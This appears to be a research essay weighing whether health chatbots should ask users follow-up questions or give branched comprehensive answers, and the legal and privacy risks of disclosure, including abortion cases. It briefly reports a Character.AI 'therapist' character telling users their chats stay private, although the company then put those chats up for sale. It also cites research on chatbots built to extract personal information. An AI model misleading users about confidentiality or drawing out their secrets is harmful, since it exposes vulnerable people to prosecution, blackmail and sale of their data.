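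Newer models do better if they reason before answering. In a follow-up, *When to Stop Asking*, Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) showed models two incomplete cases and asked which one contained enough information for a verdict. GPT-5.5 chose wrongly 34% of the time without reasoning and under 2% with the most reasoning. Opus 4.5's error rate fell from 43% to 13%, but rose to 23% when the researchers added a relevant fact to the case that still lacked enough information. If this carries over to chatbots, a few details volunteered by a user could make a model too sure that it knows enough.

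When a question can be answered by a fixed rule, ordinary software can check whether any missing facts matter. *Unknown is not normal* (2026) describes a system that does this, using the model only to read the patient's notes. The system never answered too early, and it halved the number of questions asked. But somebody has to write the rule first, and no such rule exists for working out why a yeast infection keeps returning.

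Other tests measured what models do when nobody points out the gap. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models 1,000 trivia questions. Most models recognised ambiguous questions 60% to 80% of the time when asked directly, but otherwise they almost always just answered. Some of those answers may have covered several readings, because the study's categories don't separate such answers from ones that silently pick a single reading. *AbstentionBench* (2025) does separate them, and its grading accepts either a clarifying question or an answer for each possibility.

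The most direct evidence on current models and health questions comes from *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026). Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and had four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, reply to each. A reply passed if it acknowledged the gap, qualified its advice or asked for more information. Two independent clinicians each rated the same 50 of the 200 replies and passed 52% and 70% of them. Many of the cuts were clumsy, and some left a question that the models could still answer. Among the 28 replies where the cut clearly removed relevant medical information, the pass rates were slightly lower, at 46% and 68%.

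Training can teach models to cover more interpretations of a question. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) rewarded a small model for finding all the valid answers to ambiguous questions and for not inventing extra ones when a question was clear. The model wrote each answer next to its interpretation, much like the branches of the yeast answer. On questions about a passage of text, it found every valid answer 61% of the time, compared with 46% for the same model with instructions alone. But on the clear questions, only 41% of the answers it offered matched the correct one, so it often added unnecessary branches. Saparina and Lapata think this is better than silently committing to one interpretation when safety is at stake. That is reasonable for one or two extra branches, though each one makes the answer longer and gives readers another chance to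 choose wrongly.

### Problems for the reader

Length is the most obvious objection to comprehensive answers. In the ASQA study, one system simply returned retrieved passages, which averaged nearly 200 words. These covered more readings of the question than the summaries of about 65 words, but raters' overall impression was no better. The trained human writers also averaged about 65 words and covered nearly everything, so good writing can solve much of the problem when a question has few readings. Stelmakh and colleagues dropped questions with more than six readings, and Saparina and Lapata expected at most five. Saparina and Lapata suggest that clarifying questions may work better when there are more.

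Readers may also choose the wrong branch. The CDC warns that women who have had a yeast infection diagnosed by a clinician aren't necessarily better at diagnosing themselves, so a branch that begins "if you have a yeast infection" would mislead some of them. It is safer to branch on things people usually know, such as where the itching is, and to allow for doubt, as in "if you are or might be pregnant". None of the studies above observed patients looking for their own case in a branched answer, so the error rate is unknown.

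Some branches will alarm people they don't apply to. A man with an itchy foreskin may read "diabetes" and fear he has it. Figures can put the risk in proportion. *Insulin Resistance, Metabolic Syndrome, and Inflammatory Skin Disease* cites a study at a sexual health clinic in which 13.8% of men with yeast balanitis had type 2 diabetes, compared with 4.2% of men without symptoms. The sample answer could add that most men with the infection don't have diabetes, though the test would still be worth suggesting.

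An answer should start with the danger signs that apply to everyone, so that people who stop reading early or follow the advice for the wrong group will still have seen them. After that, it should separate groups only where the advice differs, which keeps it short and gives readers fewer chances to pick the wrong group.

An answer that covers every group can end by inviting the user to say more. Even an optional invitation will probably draw out some personal details, as follow-up questions did from the people Kaleva and colleagues interviewed. But the user already has a usable answer by then, and can judge whether a more specific one is worth sharing those details for.

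## The case for asking follow-up questions

Inviting people to say more only helps those who know which details matter. Suppose a woman who asks about the best birth control pill also has migraine with aura, in which flashing lights or blind spots often come before the headache. Doctors advise women with this condition against pills that contain oestrogen, because these pills raise their risk of stroke. If she thinks of her headaches as a separate problem, she won't mention them unless the chatbot asks.

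A comprehensive answer could list migraine with aura among its warnings, and she might realise that it applies to her. Listing warnings works for a handful of conditions that people know they have, but much less well for unexplained symptoms, where the next useful question depends on the last reply. The main objection to the privacy argument is that it leaves users to decide which details to reveal, when they often don't know which ones matter.

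Even when users leave things out, follow-up questions help only if the chatbot asks for the right details and the replies improve its answer.

### What people leave out

The best evidence that people struggle to supply the details comes from a randomised experiment at the University of Oxford, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios written by doctors, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS's.

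The researchers also gave the models the full text of each scenario directly. The table shows how often each model named at least one relevant condition.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

The participants' own final answers were much worse. Those who used a chatbot named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, and those who didn't use a chatbot did better. The two groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action.

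The process lost information at two stages. When participants rather than researchers supplied the details, the models' success rate fell by about 26 percentage points on average. The success rate of the participants' written answers was at least another 34 points lower. Follow-up questions directly address the first loss. They might also reduce the second, because the models suggested about two conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and a model with more details could offer a shorter and better list. But Bean and colleagues didn't vary how much the models asked, so their experiment doesn't show how much follow-up questions would reduce either loss.

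They read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those participants mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and the other nine never did. Missing details weren't the only problem. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

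The models date from 2024, and the participants were acting out a script. Someone with a real headache may find it easier to describe because they know how it feels, but they have no page of notes showing which facts a doctor would want. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is among today's users.

People leave out details in real conversations too. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025), the Duke study of 11,000 health conversations mentioned earlier, drew its dataset, HealthChat-11K, from two public collections of chatbot conversations. In one conversation, a user asked how to reduce a laboratory value and only later added that a clinician had called it genetic and said nothing could be done about it. In others, users asked for recommendations and then revealed that their doctor had already ruled them out. Paruchuri and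 colleagues don't estimate how common such cases are.

Their figures also suggest a practical difficulty with asking follow-up questions. The average message was 24 tokens, or somewhat under 20 words, and in 55% of the conversations the user sent only one message. Many of those users may have got what they wanted. Others might have answered a follow-up question, or might have left if the chatbot had asked one instead of helping.

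Missing details about a patient can greatly affect a diagnosis. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* reports that on three sets of multiple-choice medical questions, one model, Qwen3-30B, answered between 58% and 69% correctly with limited information about the patient and between 86% and 91% with full information. The gap is probably smaller for many everyday questions, because in exam cases like these the missing facts usually decide the answer.

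### Google's Wayfinding AI

The most detailed study of how people react to a chatbot that asks follow-up questions is Google's *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built a chatbot called Wayfinding AI by adjusting Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's standard models, to ask users for missing context. They revised it over three rounds of interviews with a total of 33 Americans, who each brought their own health question, on topics including rib pain, tinnitus, perimenopause and ovarian cysts.

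The first round, with ten people who wanted to understand their symptoms, compared two versions. One answered immediately and then asked questions. The other was instructed to ask at least four questions before answering. Eight of the ten preferred the version that asked first. Several liked not having to work out how much to say, and one compared it to talking to a doctor.

The second round, with 11 people, included questions about treatment and managing known conditions. This version gave longer answers and didn't always put its questions in the same place. Six people preferred it to ordinary Gemini and three preferred Gemini, but only one directly answered any of its questions. Some hadn't noticed them, and others thought they were meant for reflection. "They're just questions for me to ask myself and to think about," one man said. When the questions seemed to start from a wrong assumption,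 a woman with osteoporosis volunteered her age (56) and sex and asked for more specific advice.

She knew that her age and sex mattered, so she didn't need a follow-up question about them. People often know this, and the privacy argument is mostly about those two details. The case for asking is stronger for details whose importance is less obvious, such as a past infection or a second medicine.

In the third round, Sayres and colleagues tried a two-column layout, with the conversation and the chatbot's questions on the left and the best answer so far on the right. Of the 12 participants, six preferred this layout and four preferred a single column, which one woman found less confusing. All of them wanted the answer visible from the start instead of hidden behind a button.

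The final version kept the two columns. In *Towards better health conversations*, a summary for Google's research blog, Schaekermann and Sayres (2025) explain that the chatbot asks up to three questions at each turn and always gives a provisional answer, so a user who doesn't want to reply still has something to read. If the user does reply, the chatbot revises that answer and explains how the new information changed it.

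### The comparison with ordinary Gemini

Sayres and colleagues then recruited 130 people to discuss a health question of their own with both Wayfinding AI and unmodified Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each participant spent at least three minutes with each chatbot, in random order and without knowing which was which. They rated each one after using it and compared the two at the end.

| Measure | Rated separately | Compared side by side |
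|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Wayfinding AI higher | Wayfinding AI preferred |
| Relevance of the questions it asked | Wayfinding AI higher | Wayfinding AI preferred |
| Fit to the user's situation | Wayfinding AI higher | Wayfinding AI preferred |
| Understanding the user's goal | Wayfinding AI higher | Wayfinding AI preferred |
| Efficiency | Wayfinding AI higher | No clear preference |
| Ease of use | No clear difference | No clear preference |
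| Help in achieving the goal | Not rated | No clear preference |
| Choice for a future topic | Not rated | No clear preference |

People found the chatbot that asked questions more helpful and better suited to their situation, so it is surprising that they showed no clear preference for using it next time (last row). The unfamiliar layout may have put some of them off. They may also have felt that the better answer wasn't worth the extra effort, or was worth it only for some topics.

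Wayfinding AI asked a specific question (such as "Have you had any recent infections, surgeries or injuries?") in its first reply in 88% of the conversations that participants shared. Ordinary Gemini did this in 8% and asked nothing in 90%. Conversations about the cause of symptoms averaged 4.96 turns with Wayfinding AI and 3.29 with Gemini. On other topics, conversations with Wayfinding AI were shorter (3.43 turns against 4.44), though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. This fits the interviews, in which people who preferred ordinary Gemini mostly felt that their question didn't need narrowing down.

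The study provides little evidence about people with something to hide. Its participants had volunteered to discuss a health question, and the researchers gave them anonymous accounts and told them not to identify themselves. All were 21 or older, so the study could not include a 15-year-old asking about parental consent. The researchers also excluded questions about mental health. Levy and colleagues wanted to protect people who fear that someone will read their conversations, but such people were unlikely to sign up.

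The comparison also doesn't show whether the questions or the layout made the difference, since Wayfinding AI had both and ordinary Gemini had neither, as Sayres and colleagues acknowledge. It also lacked the kind of answer Levy and colleagues recommend. Ordinary Gemini often writes at length, but nobody had told it to cover each relevant group. A fairer test of the privacy argument would put a good comprehensive answer in the right-hand column and compare people who saw questions beside it with people who didn't.

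Finally, the researchers measured what people thought of the conversations, not whether the answers were correct or anyone's health improved. An experiment outside health suggests that this distinction matters. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions with a chatbot, such as choosing a flat or buying earbuds. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Some of the chatbot's recommendations were designed to break a requirement in the instructions, such as a lock that couldn't be installed in time.

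The people who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were especially likely to accept a fault in the part of the decision that a question had covered, even though their answer had nothing to do with the requirement the chatbot broke. Most participants had said they always or often checked details themselves when working with AI.

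Nobody has repeated this with health questions, where people may be more careful because more is at stake. But the effect would be dangerous if it carried over, because a woman who has just told a chatbot about her migraines may assume that it has taken them into account and stop looking for the warning that applies to her. Being asked questions could also account for some of the satisfaction with Wayfinding AI, whether or not the questions improved its answers.

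### Whether chatbots ask for the right things

Asking for personal details at random would take users' time and reduce their privacy without any benefit. The standard test of whether models ask when they should is part of HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025 with marking criteria written by doctors. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes HealthBench's seven themes, including context-seeking, which tests whether a model asks for important clinical details when they are missing.

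Recent overall scores are a poor measure of this skill. The software company Vellum lists results for HealthBench Professional, a later version, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4%, Claude Fable 5 60.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol 60.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 56.6%. But as *InclusionMed* (2026) explains, its 525 cases are questions from clinicians, who know much better than the public which details to include. A model could score well on these and still fail to ask a worried teenager for an obvious missing detail.

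*MedPsy* (2026) reports a separate context-seeking score for a small medical model. The model scored 71.7 on that theme in the original HealthBench, compared with 74.0 overall and 81.7 for recognising emergencies. On a harder selection of the conversations, context awareness was one of its two weakest qualities. The grading program was different from OpenAI's, so these scores can only be compared with others in *MedPsy*.

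OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant failed to ask for necessary context less often than either the company's older models or doctors did, but it doesn't say how much less often. It had doctors write replies to typical health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access, and other doctors compared these with its models' replies. The doctors who wrote the replies were responding to a chat, and many of them would probably ask more in a consultation, so the result doesn't show that the model takes a better medical history.

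Even a model that asks often may not benefit from the replies. MediQ, a benchmark from 2024, gives a model part of a patient's case and lets it request the rest. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites MediQ's finding that simply telling models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse. A poorly chosen question can add unhelpful information, leaving the model with a longer conversation to reason through and more to distract it.

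Choosing the questions carefully seems to fix at least some of this. *MedClarify* (2026) describes a system that, roughly, keeps a list of possible diagnoses and asks the question whose answer should do most to distinguish between them. If a patient's cough could be pneumonia or asthma, asking about fever is more useful than asking about tiredness, which either could cause. In tests on real published cases with parts hidden, the system diagnosed more accurately than the same model did when it asked no questions or chose its own. When the hidden part was the laboratory results, the improvement was 11.5 percentage points, though a chatbot user may not have any laboratory results to give.

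Tests on stored cases probably overstate how well models that ask questions perform. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with a language model playing each participant, and the simulated participants named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real ones did. A simulated patient is given the whole case and always replies, while real people skip questions, misunderstand them or don't know the answer.

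How a chatbot asks questions matters as well as what it asks. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test for chatbots that deal with patients, marks a chatbot down for consistently asking several questions at once when it should ask them one at a time. Wayfinding AI asks up to three together. Asking questions together shortens the conversation, but the user may answer one and overlook the others.

### When a personal detail makes the answer worse

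The argument so far has assumed that giving a model more details never makes its answer worse, but some details do. Shaier, Bennett, Hunter and Kann (2023), in *Emerging Challenges in Personalized Medicine*, took biomedical questions whose correct answers don't depend on ethnicity, sex or sexual orientation, and added those details anyway. The additions changed up to 23% of the answers from a system that worked from text and up to 15% from one that used a database of linked facts. Both systems are now obsolete, but the test design is still useful because any change in an answer was unjustified.

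Omar and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half invented. Each case appeared in 32 versions with the same medical facts. One version had no label, and the others described the patient as, for instance, Black, homeless, transgender or high-income. Across more than 1.7 million outputs, labels such as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ made the models more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, the models suggested a mental health assessment about six or seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate. They recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients labelled as high-income.

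The models in that test were making a clinician's decisions about emergency patients, so the exact figures don't apply to someone asking a chatbot about contraception, but the risk is still there. For example, a gay man who reveals his sexual orientation to find out which infections to test for could also get mental health advice he doesn't need.

This gives Levy and colleagues another reason against asking, besides privacy, but it applies only to details that shouldn't affect the answer. A detail is medically relevant to a question if a well-informed doctor would change the advice because of it, with everything else about the person staying the same. If a detail changes the model's advice but wouldn't change the doctor's, the model is responding to a stereotype. The same detail can be relevant to one question and harmful in another, as these examples show.

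| Detail | Where it should change the advice | Where it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Having sex with men | Which tests for sexually transmitted infections to suggest | Whether a sprained ankle calls for a mental health assessment |
| Sex | Whether menstruation could explain low iron | How quickly to get help for crushing chest pain |
| Income | Which clinic someone can afford | Whether a head injury needs a scan |
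| Age | Whether a smoker can take a pill containing oestrogen | Whether a question about sex deserves a full answer |

Levy and colleagues studied the opposite fault, in which a model gives advice that suits someone else because it lacks a relevant detail. Asking for that detail can fix the problem, but asking for an irrelevant one can cause the fault that Omar and colleagues found. A developer could test for both faults by changing one detail at a time and having doctors who haven't seen the model's answers judge whether the advice should change.

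As in the yeast answer, it often helps to name the fact that affects the advice instead of the group a person belongs to. For a question about iron, "Do you have periods?" is more useful than "Are you a woman?", since many women no longer menstruate. Asking this way can also reveal less about the person, though a question about periods can itself be sensitive where abortion is illegal.

A model can sound fair to everyone and still ignore personal details that should change its advice, such as having no clinic within reach. *WHBench* (2026) graded 22 models on women's health questions. They scored between 78% and 93% for inclusive language and avoiding bias, but between 0.7% and 19% for taking account of social circumstances that affect health, such as difficulty getting care. The test didn't add labels to see whether the advice changed, so it can't show how current models would do on the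 cases from 2025.

### What people say about being asked

Several of Google's participants said that questions made the conversation feel more personal. The best available study found that people with questions about sexual health were also fairly willing to answer, though they might be expected to object more. For *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)* (2025), Nadarzynski, Knights and colleagues surveyed 1,287 people in the UK in 2022, most of them from ethnic minorities, about a chatbot that would assess their risk of sexually transmitted infections. They then interviewed 41 of the respondents, who also tried an existing sexual health chatbot.

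Survey respondents rated how comfortable they would be disclosing 21 kinds of information, from 1 (very comfortable) to 5 (very uncomfortable). Demographic details such as age averaged 1.66, sensitive health information 2.26 and details that identify a person 2.56. The averages didn't differ significantly between ethnic groups. In the interviews, people were generally willing to give their age or sex, and many were happy to describe symptoms or condom use as long as they stayed anonymous. They were more reluctant to give a name or phone number, and one interviewee didn't want all that information linked to an email address.

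This ordering is fairly good news for anyone who wants chatbots to ask, because age, sex and symptoms can change medical advice, while a name or phone number almost never does. But a chatbot account often includes an email address, so a user who gives only an age and a symptom may still be identifiable.

The interviewees thought 10 to 20 questions would be ideal. They expected generic and inaccurate advice if the chatbot asked only a few, and expected people to give up if it asked too many. One suggested a limit of ten minutes. The interviewees had in mind a full risk assessment, which people start because they want to answer questions about themselves. Somebody who asks a chatbot why a yeast infection keeps returning would probably put up with far fewer questions.

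Participants were willing to give demographic details other than ethnicity. Many worried that questions about minority status would reinforce stereotypes, and most wanted the chatbot to ask about behaviour instead. One said that age and the type of sexual relationship indicated risk much better than skin colour.

Nadarzynski and colleagues collected their data before ChatGPT became popular and mostly from people under 30. Their survey also asked what people would be comfortable disclosing, which can differ from what they disclose when they have a real worry. Kaleva and colleagues interviewed American women who had asked chatbots about pregnancy and abortion after the legal risks in the US had changed. Most of them had deliberately kept something from a chatbot.

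The UK participants suggested that questions would be easier to answer if the chatbot explained at the start who could see the replies, gave a reason for each question and let people skip any they didn't like. One participant was willing to answer questions about their community if the chatbot first explained that some groups were at higher risk and asked permission. Giving a reason also lets people judge whether a question is relevant. A woman who learns that the chatbot is asking about migraines because some pills raise the risk of stroke can check which pills those are, even if she doesn't reply.

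## What users risk when they reveal personal details

Premise 3 of the privacy argument is that revealing personal details puts users at real risk. The size of that risk depends on who obtains the details and what they can do with them.

Suppose a 16-year-old in Idaho asks a chatbot how she could get an abortion, and it asks for her age and state. Idaho bans almost all abortions, and *Digital Privacy for Reproductive Choice in the Post-Roe Era* (Huq and Wexler, 2023) notes that people who perform them there face two to five years in prison. The ban exempts the patient, but a separate 2023 law sets the same penalty for an adult who shelters or drives a pregnant minor to help her get an abortion and intends to hide it from her parents. A federal appeals court let most of that law take effect in December 2024. If the girl's older sister were prosecuted for driving her to a clinic in Oregon,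 the prosecutor would have to prove the girl's age, which is one of the details the chatbot asked for.

### The company and its training data

The company that runs the chatbot gets her reply first and stores it with her account. Usually no person reads it. OpenAI uses software to scan conversations for signs of danger and passes some to human reviewers, who report users to the police if they find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026) describe two such reports in their Washington Post investigation, *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*. One concerned a Florida man who had repeatedly threatened to rape and murder his ex-girlfriend, and the other a man in Brazil who wanted to hire a hit man. A question about abortion falls far short of that standard, but OpenAI sets that standard itself and won't disclose how many users it has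 reported.

A user's reply may also become training data. In Healthcare Brew's *How safe are chatbots for health data?*, Stanford privacy researcher Jennifer King explains that AI companies train on consumers' chats by default and reveal little about how they clean them. Software can remove phone numbers fairly easily, but it has much more trouble removing a diagnosis mentioned in passing. A model may memorise whatever remains and later repeat it. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) cites a test of older models in which 16.9% of outputs contained memorised personal information.

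Training a model on this girl's messages is probably one of the smaller risks to her. Idaho has roughly 14,000 girls aged 16, so a model that repeated her age and state wouldn't expose her. It would be different if she had named her school or her boyfriend.

### Which privacy laws apply

HIPAA, the main US federal law on health privacy, binds only health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and contractors that handle patient records for any of them. Many people assume that US law protects health information more broadly, wherever it goes. A hospital that offers its patients a chatbot normally has to make the supplier follow HIPAA too. A consumer chatbot that someone opens at home usually falls outside the law, even if she types in exactly what she would have told a doctor.

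The risk also extends to medical records or device data that a user lets a chatbot read. *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, quotes an EPIC lawyer who warned that sharing records with the service "would remove the HIPAA protection from those records". HIPAA still protects the hospital's copy, but OpenAI's terms govern the copy the user shares. The Federal Trade Commission can still act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises.

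In any case, HIPAA would protect the girl less than she might expect. It generally lets parents see a child's records and lets hospitals give records to police who have a warrant or court order. A 2024 rule barred hospitals from disclosing records for investigations into lawful reproductive care, but a federal judge in Texas struck it down in June 2025.

Washington State passed its My Health My Data Act in 2023 to cover companies that HIPAA leaves out. A company needs a user's consent to collect or share health data beyond what is necessary for the service she asked for, and separate signed permission to sell any of it. She can also demand that the company delete her data, and she can sue. The Act expressly covers reproductive health and anything a company infers about someone's health. A chatbot could probably still ask about migraines before recommending a pill, because the recommendation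 depends on whether the user has them. The Act protects people who live in Washington or whose data a company collects there, so a user in Idaho may have no claim.

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) goes further, forbidding companies to process data about a person's health, sex life or sexual orientation unless a listed exception applies. For a consumer chatbot, the most relevant exception is the user's explicit consent to a stated purpose. In October 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that an online order for pharmacy medicines counts as health data even if the medicines need no prescription. By that reasoning, a question about abortion pills is probably health data even before the chatbot asks anything. A girl in Dublin therefore has stronger rights against the company than a girl in Boise, though neither law is meant to stop police who have a valid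 court order.

### Buyers and attackers

A company that promises to protect users' chats may also try to sell them if it goes bankrupt. Character.AI, whose chatbots play invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform, including users' chats, up for auction. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, as Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarises their case from a press release by California's attorney general. The planned sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. The company had linked each chat to the user's profile, and the data included IP addresses, which give a rough location. Some users had confided in characters posing as therapists or physicians.

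The attorneys general also pointed out that Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that it didn't sell personal information. One of its "therapist" characters assured testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me," according to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. A week before the auction, users had little idea who might get their chats. The only publicly named bidder had existed for one day when the company picked it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*.

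US bankruptcy law lets a court approve a sale that breaks a company's privacy policy, once an independent ombudsman has had the chance to advise on it. The attorneys general asked the court to reject this sale before the auction, which the company had scheduled for 1 December 2026. A court could also approve such a sale but exclude minors' accounts. If it identified minors by their registered ages, a 16-year-old girl would be safer having given her real age, because her chats would be transferred if she had claimed to be 19.

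Attackers can also use health data for blackmail. In 2020 a hacker who had stolen records from Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics, demanded money from thousands of its patients. A blackmailer needs a way to contact the victim as well as a secret, so the email address on the girl's account would be more useful to him than her age or state. Software faults can expose chats too, as in March 2023, when a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations.

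### Family members and opponents in court

A parent or partner can read what is on an unlocked phone without any technical skill. The parental controls OpenAI introduced in September 2025 didn't let parents read their children's chats, but a parent holding the phone can open the app. The girl's parents already know her age and state, but they would learn from her question that she may be pregnant.

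An opponent in a lawsuit can demand a user's chats through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant evidence. Waldvogel and De Vynck describe a boy, identified in court papers as R.K.C., who sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube in 2023 over social media addiction and was still 15 when their article appeared. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT conversations, including one in which he asked what his father had meant by a remark about the settlement. By late July 2026 he had settled with three of the companies and dropped his claim against Meta. One of his lawyers said the logs did not affect the outcome, but they are now on the public record.

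In a Michigan case, a tyre salesman whose former employer was suing him had asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted. The employer used the conversation to argue that he had tampered with evidence. In August 2026 the judge let the suit continue and ordered the salesman to pay some of the employer's legal fees.

The girl might face legal discovery if her parents fought over custody or if someone sued a person who had helped her. Huq and Wexler note that Texas lets any private person sue someone who helps with a banned abortion and seek at least $10,000, and that Idaho and Oklahoma have also let private citizens seek penalties from abortion providers and others. Deleting the chats may not help, because courts can order companies to keep them. From May until September 2025, a court hearing a copyright suit against OpenAI made the company keep even the chats that users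 had deleted.

If she had told a doctor or lawyer instead, she might have been able to keep the conversation out of court by claiming privilege, which protects communications in certain confidential relationships. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive under investigation for fraud, discussed possible defences with Claude, and agents found the chats on devices they seized under a warrant. He claimed privilege, but in February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that prosecutors could read the chats because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner's lawyers hadn't told him to consult it. A jury convicted him in May. More than a dozen large US law firms have since advised clients on using chatbots, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers should alert clients that AI prompts can be used in court*.

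The Heppner ruling concerned legal advice, and other judges don't have to follow it, so a court could in theory treat health conversations differently. But a specialist in evidence law told Waldvogel and De Vynck that courts were very unlikely to recognise any privilege for chatbots unless legislators created one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for such protection. Huq and Wexler propose a narrower privilege that would keep data about abortion out of investigations and trials aimed at restricting abortion.

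### What the police need

US police generally need a search warrant to make a company hand over what someone wrote. A judge issues one only if there is probable cause to believe the search will find evidence of a crime, and the warrant must describe what the police may take. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that this constitutional rule protects prompts as it does emails, and notes that OpenAI accepts it. Account information has weaker protection. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which covers email and similar services, police can get a customer's name, address, payment details and connection records with a subpoena, which a judge does not have to approve first.

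Police can avoid all this by asking the user for access. Michael Price, a lawyer at the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, told Waldvogel and De Vynck that chats often reach criminal cases because people let officers look through their phones. "They shouldn't, but they do," he said. A Missouri student suspected of damaging 17 cars agreed to a search in September 2025. Officers found that on the night of the damage he had asked ChatGPT whether anyone could know it was him. He pleaded guilty and got five years' probation.

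Waldvogel and De Vynck found chatbot logs cited in 12 court cases over two years. The true number is higher, because police and civil litigants don't have to present everything they collect. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier but still very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

The first known federal search warrant for ChatGPT user data became public in October 2025. Pfefferkorn's *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* describes the case. An undercover agent had been talking to the unidentified administrator of websites that hosted child sexual abuse material, and the administrator had quoted some of his ChatGPT prompts and its replies. The government asked OpenAI for the name, address, payment data and other conversations of the person who had written those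 prompts, and OpenAI complied.

Pfefferkorn considers that warrant properly limited, since investigators were looking for one suspect who had entered very specific words. But she worries that police could ask a chatbot company to identify everyone who asked about abortion pills. They have already used "reverse" warrants to make Google identify everyone who searched for a certain phrase. EFF argues that such bulk orders are unconstitutional, and courts have begun to agree. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would go to court to resist a warrant about abortion.

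California law may give OpenAI, which is based there, grounds to refuse another state's warrant for user records. Since 2022, California has barred its communications companies from handing over records under such a warrant if they know, or should know, that it concerns an abortion California allows. Police from other states must declare that their warrant does not concern such an abortion. Courts may still have to decide whether the law covers chatbots, and it might not block a warrant that mentions only another offence.

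### Abortion cases so far

No known news report describes an abortion prosecution that used chatbot logs, though one could exist without the logs having become public. The best-known case built on private messages involved Facebook. In April 2022, a 17-year-old in Norfolk, Nebraska, took abortion pills with her mother's help when she was about 28 weeks pregnant. State law already banned abortion after 20 weeks, so the case didn't depend on *Dobbs*. According to WHYY's *Nebraska cops used Facebook messages to investigate an alleged illegal abortion*, the two told police it was a stillbirth, and officers were already investigating the disposal of the remains when they sought the messages. In the messages, the mother explained how to take the pills.

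In *Facebook turned over chats used in prosecution of 17-year-old in abortion case*, Taylor (2022) reports that Meta, Facebook's owner, said the warrants arrived on 7 June, before *Dobbs*, and did not mention abortion. They came with orders that forbade Meta to disclose them. The Verge reported that the mother pleaded guilty in July 2023. She later received two years in prison, and her daughter received 90 days in jail.

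In two cases from 2026, police relied on what people told them. Jezebel's *Police Charge Woman With Murder for Allegedly Taking Abortion Pill* reports that a Georgia woman told hospital staff she had taken abortion pills, and the staff called the police. In Durham, North Carolina, police arrested an 18-year-old and her boyfriend in August after she gave birth at 31 weeks. *Young NC couple arrested after teen allegedly took abortion pills* (Solomon, 2026) reports that the search warrants drew on what the boyfriend had told officers. The district attorney had dropped all the charges by late October, according to *Charges Dropped Against Woman Who Left Her Premature Baby in the Toilet* (Ertelt, 2026), published by an anti-abortion news site.

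Such charges are a small share of all pregnancy-related charges. Walker (2026) adds in *Prosecutors Filed Over 900 Cases of “Pregnancy-Related Crimes” Since Dobbs* that most of the charges rest on laws not written with pregnancy in mind. A campaign group counted at least 210 women charged in the first year after the ruling, mostly in cases about drug or alcohol use during pregnancy, according to CBS News' *Georgia woman charged with murder after police say she took abortion pills*. A woman who tells a chatbot that she is pregnant and uses cannabis may therefore be taking a greater legal risk than one who asks about abortion.

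### When age or place makes matters worse

Arguably, hardly any of this risk depends on follow-up questions, because the girl revealed her secret when she typed the word "abortion", and her age and state are far less sensitive. An older case supports this view. Zakrzewski, Verma and Parker describe a Mississippi woman who gave police her phone after a stillbirth or death at birth. She had said she didn't know she was pregnant. Police found a web search for abortion pills from ten days earlier, which included neither her age nor her state, and it helped prosecutors charge her with killing the child. Prosecutors later dropped the charge, and a second grand jury declined to indict her.

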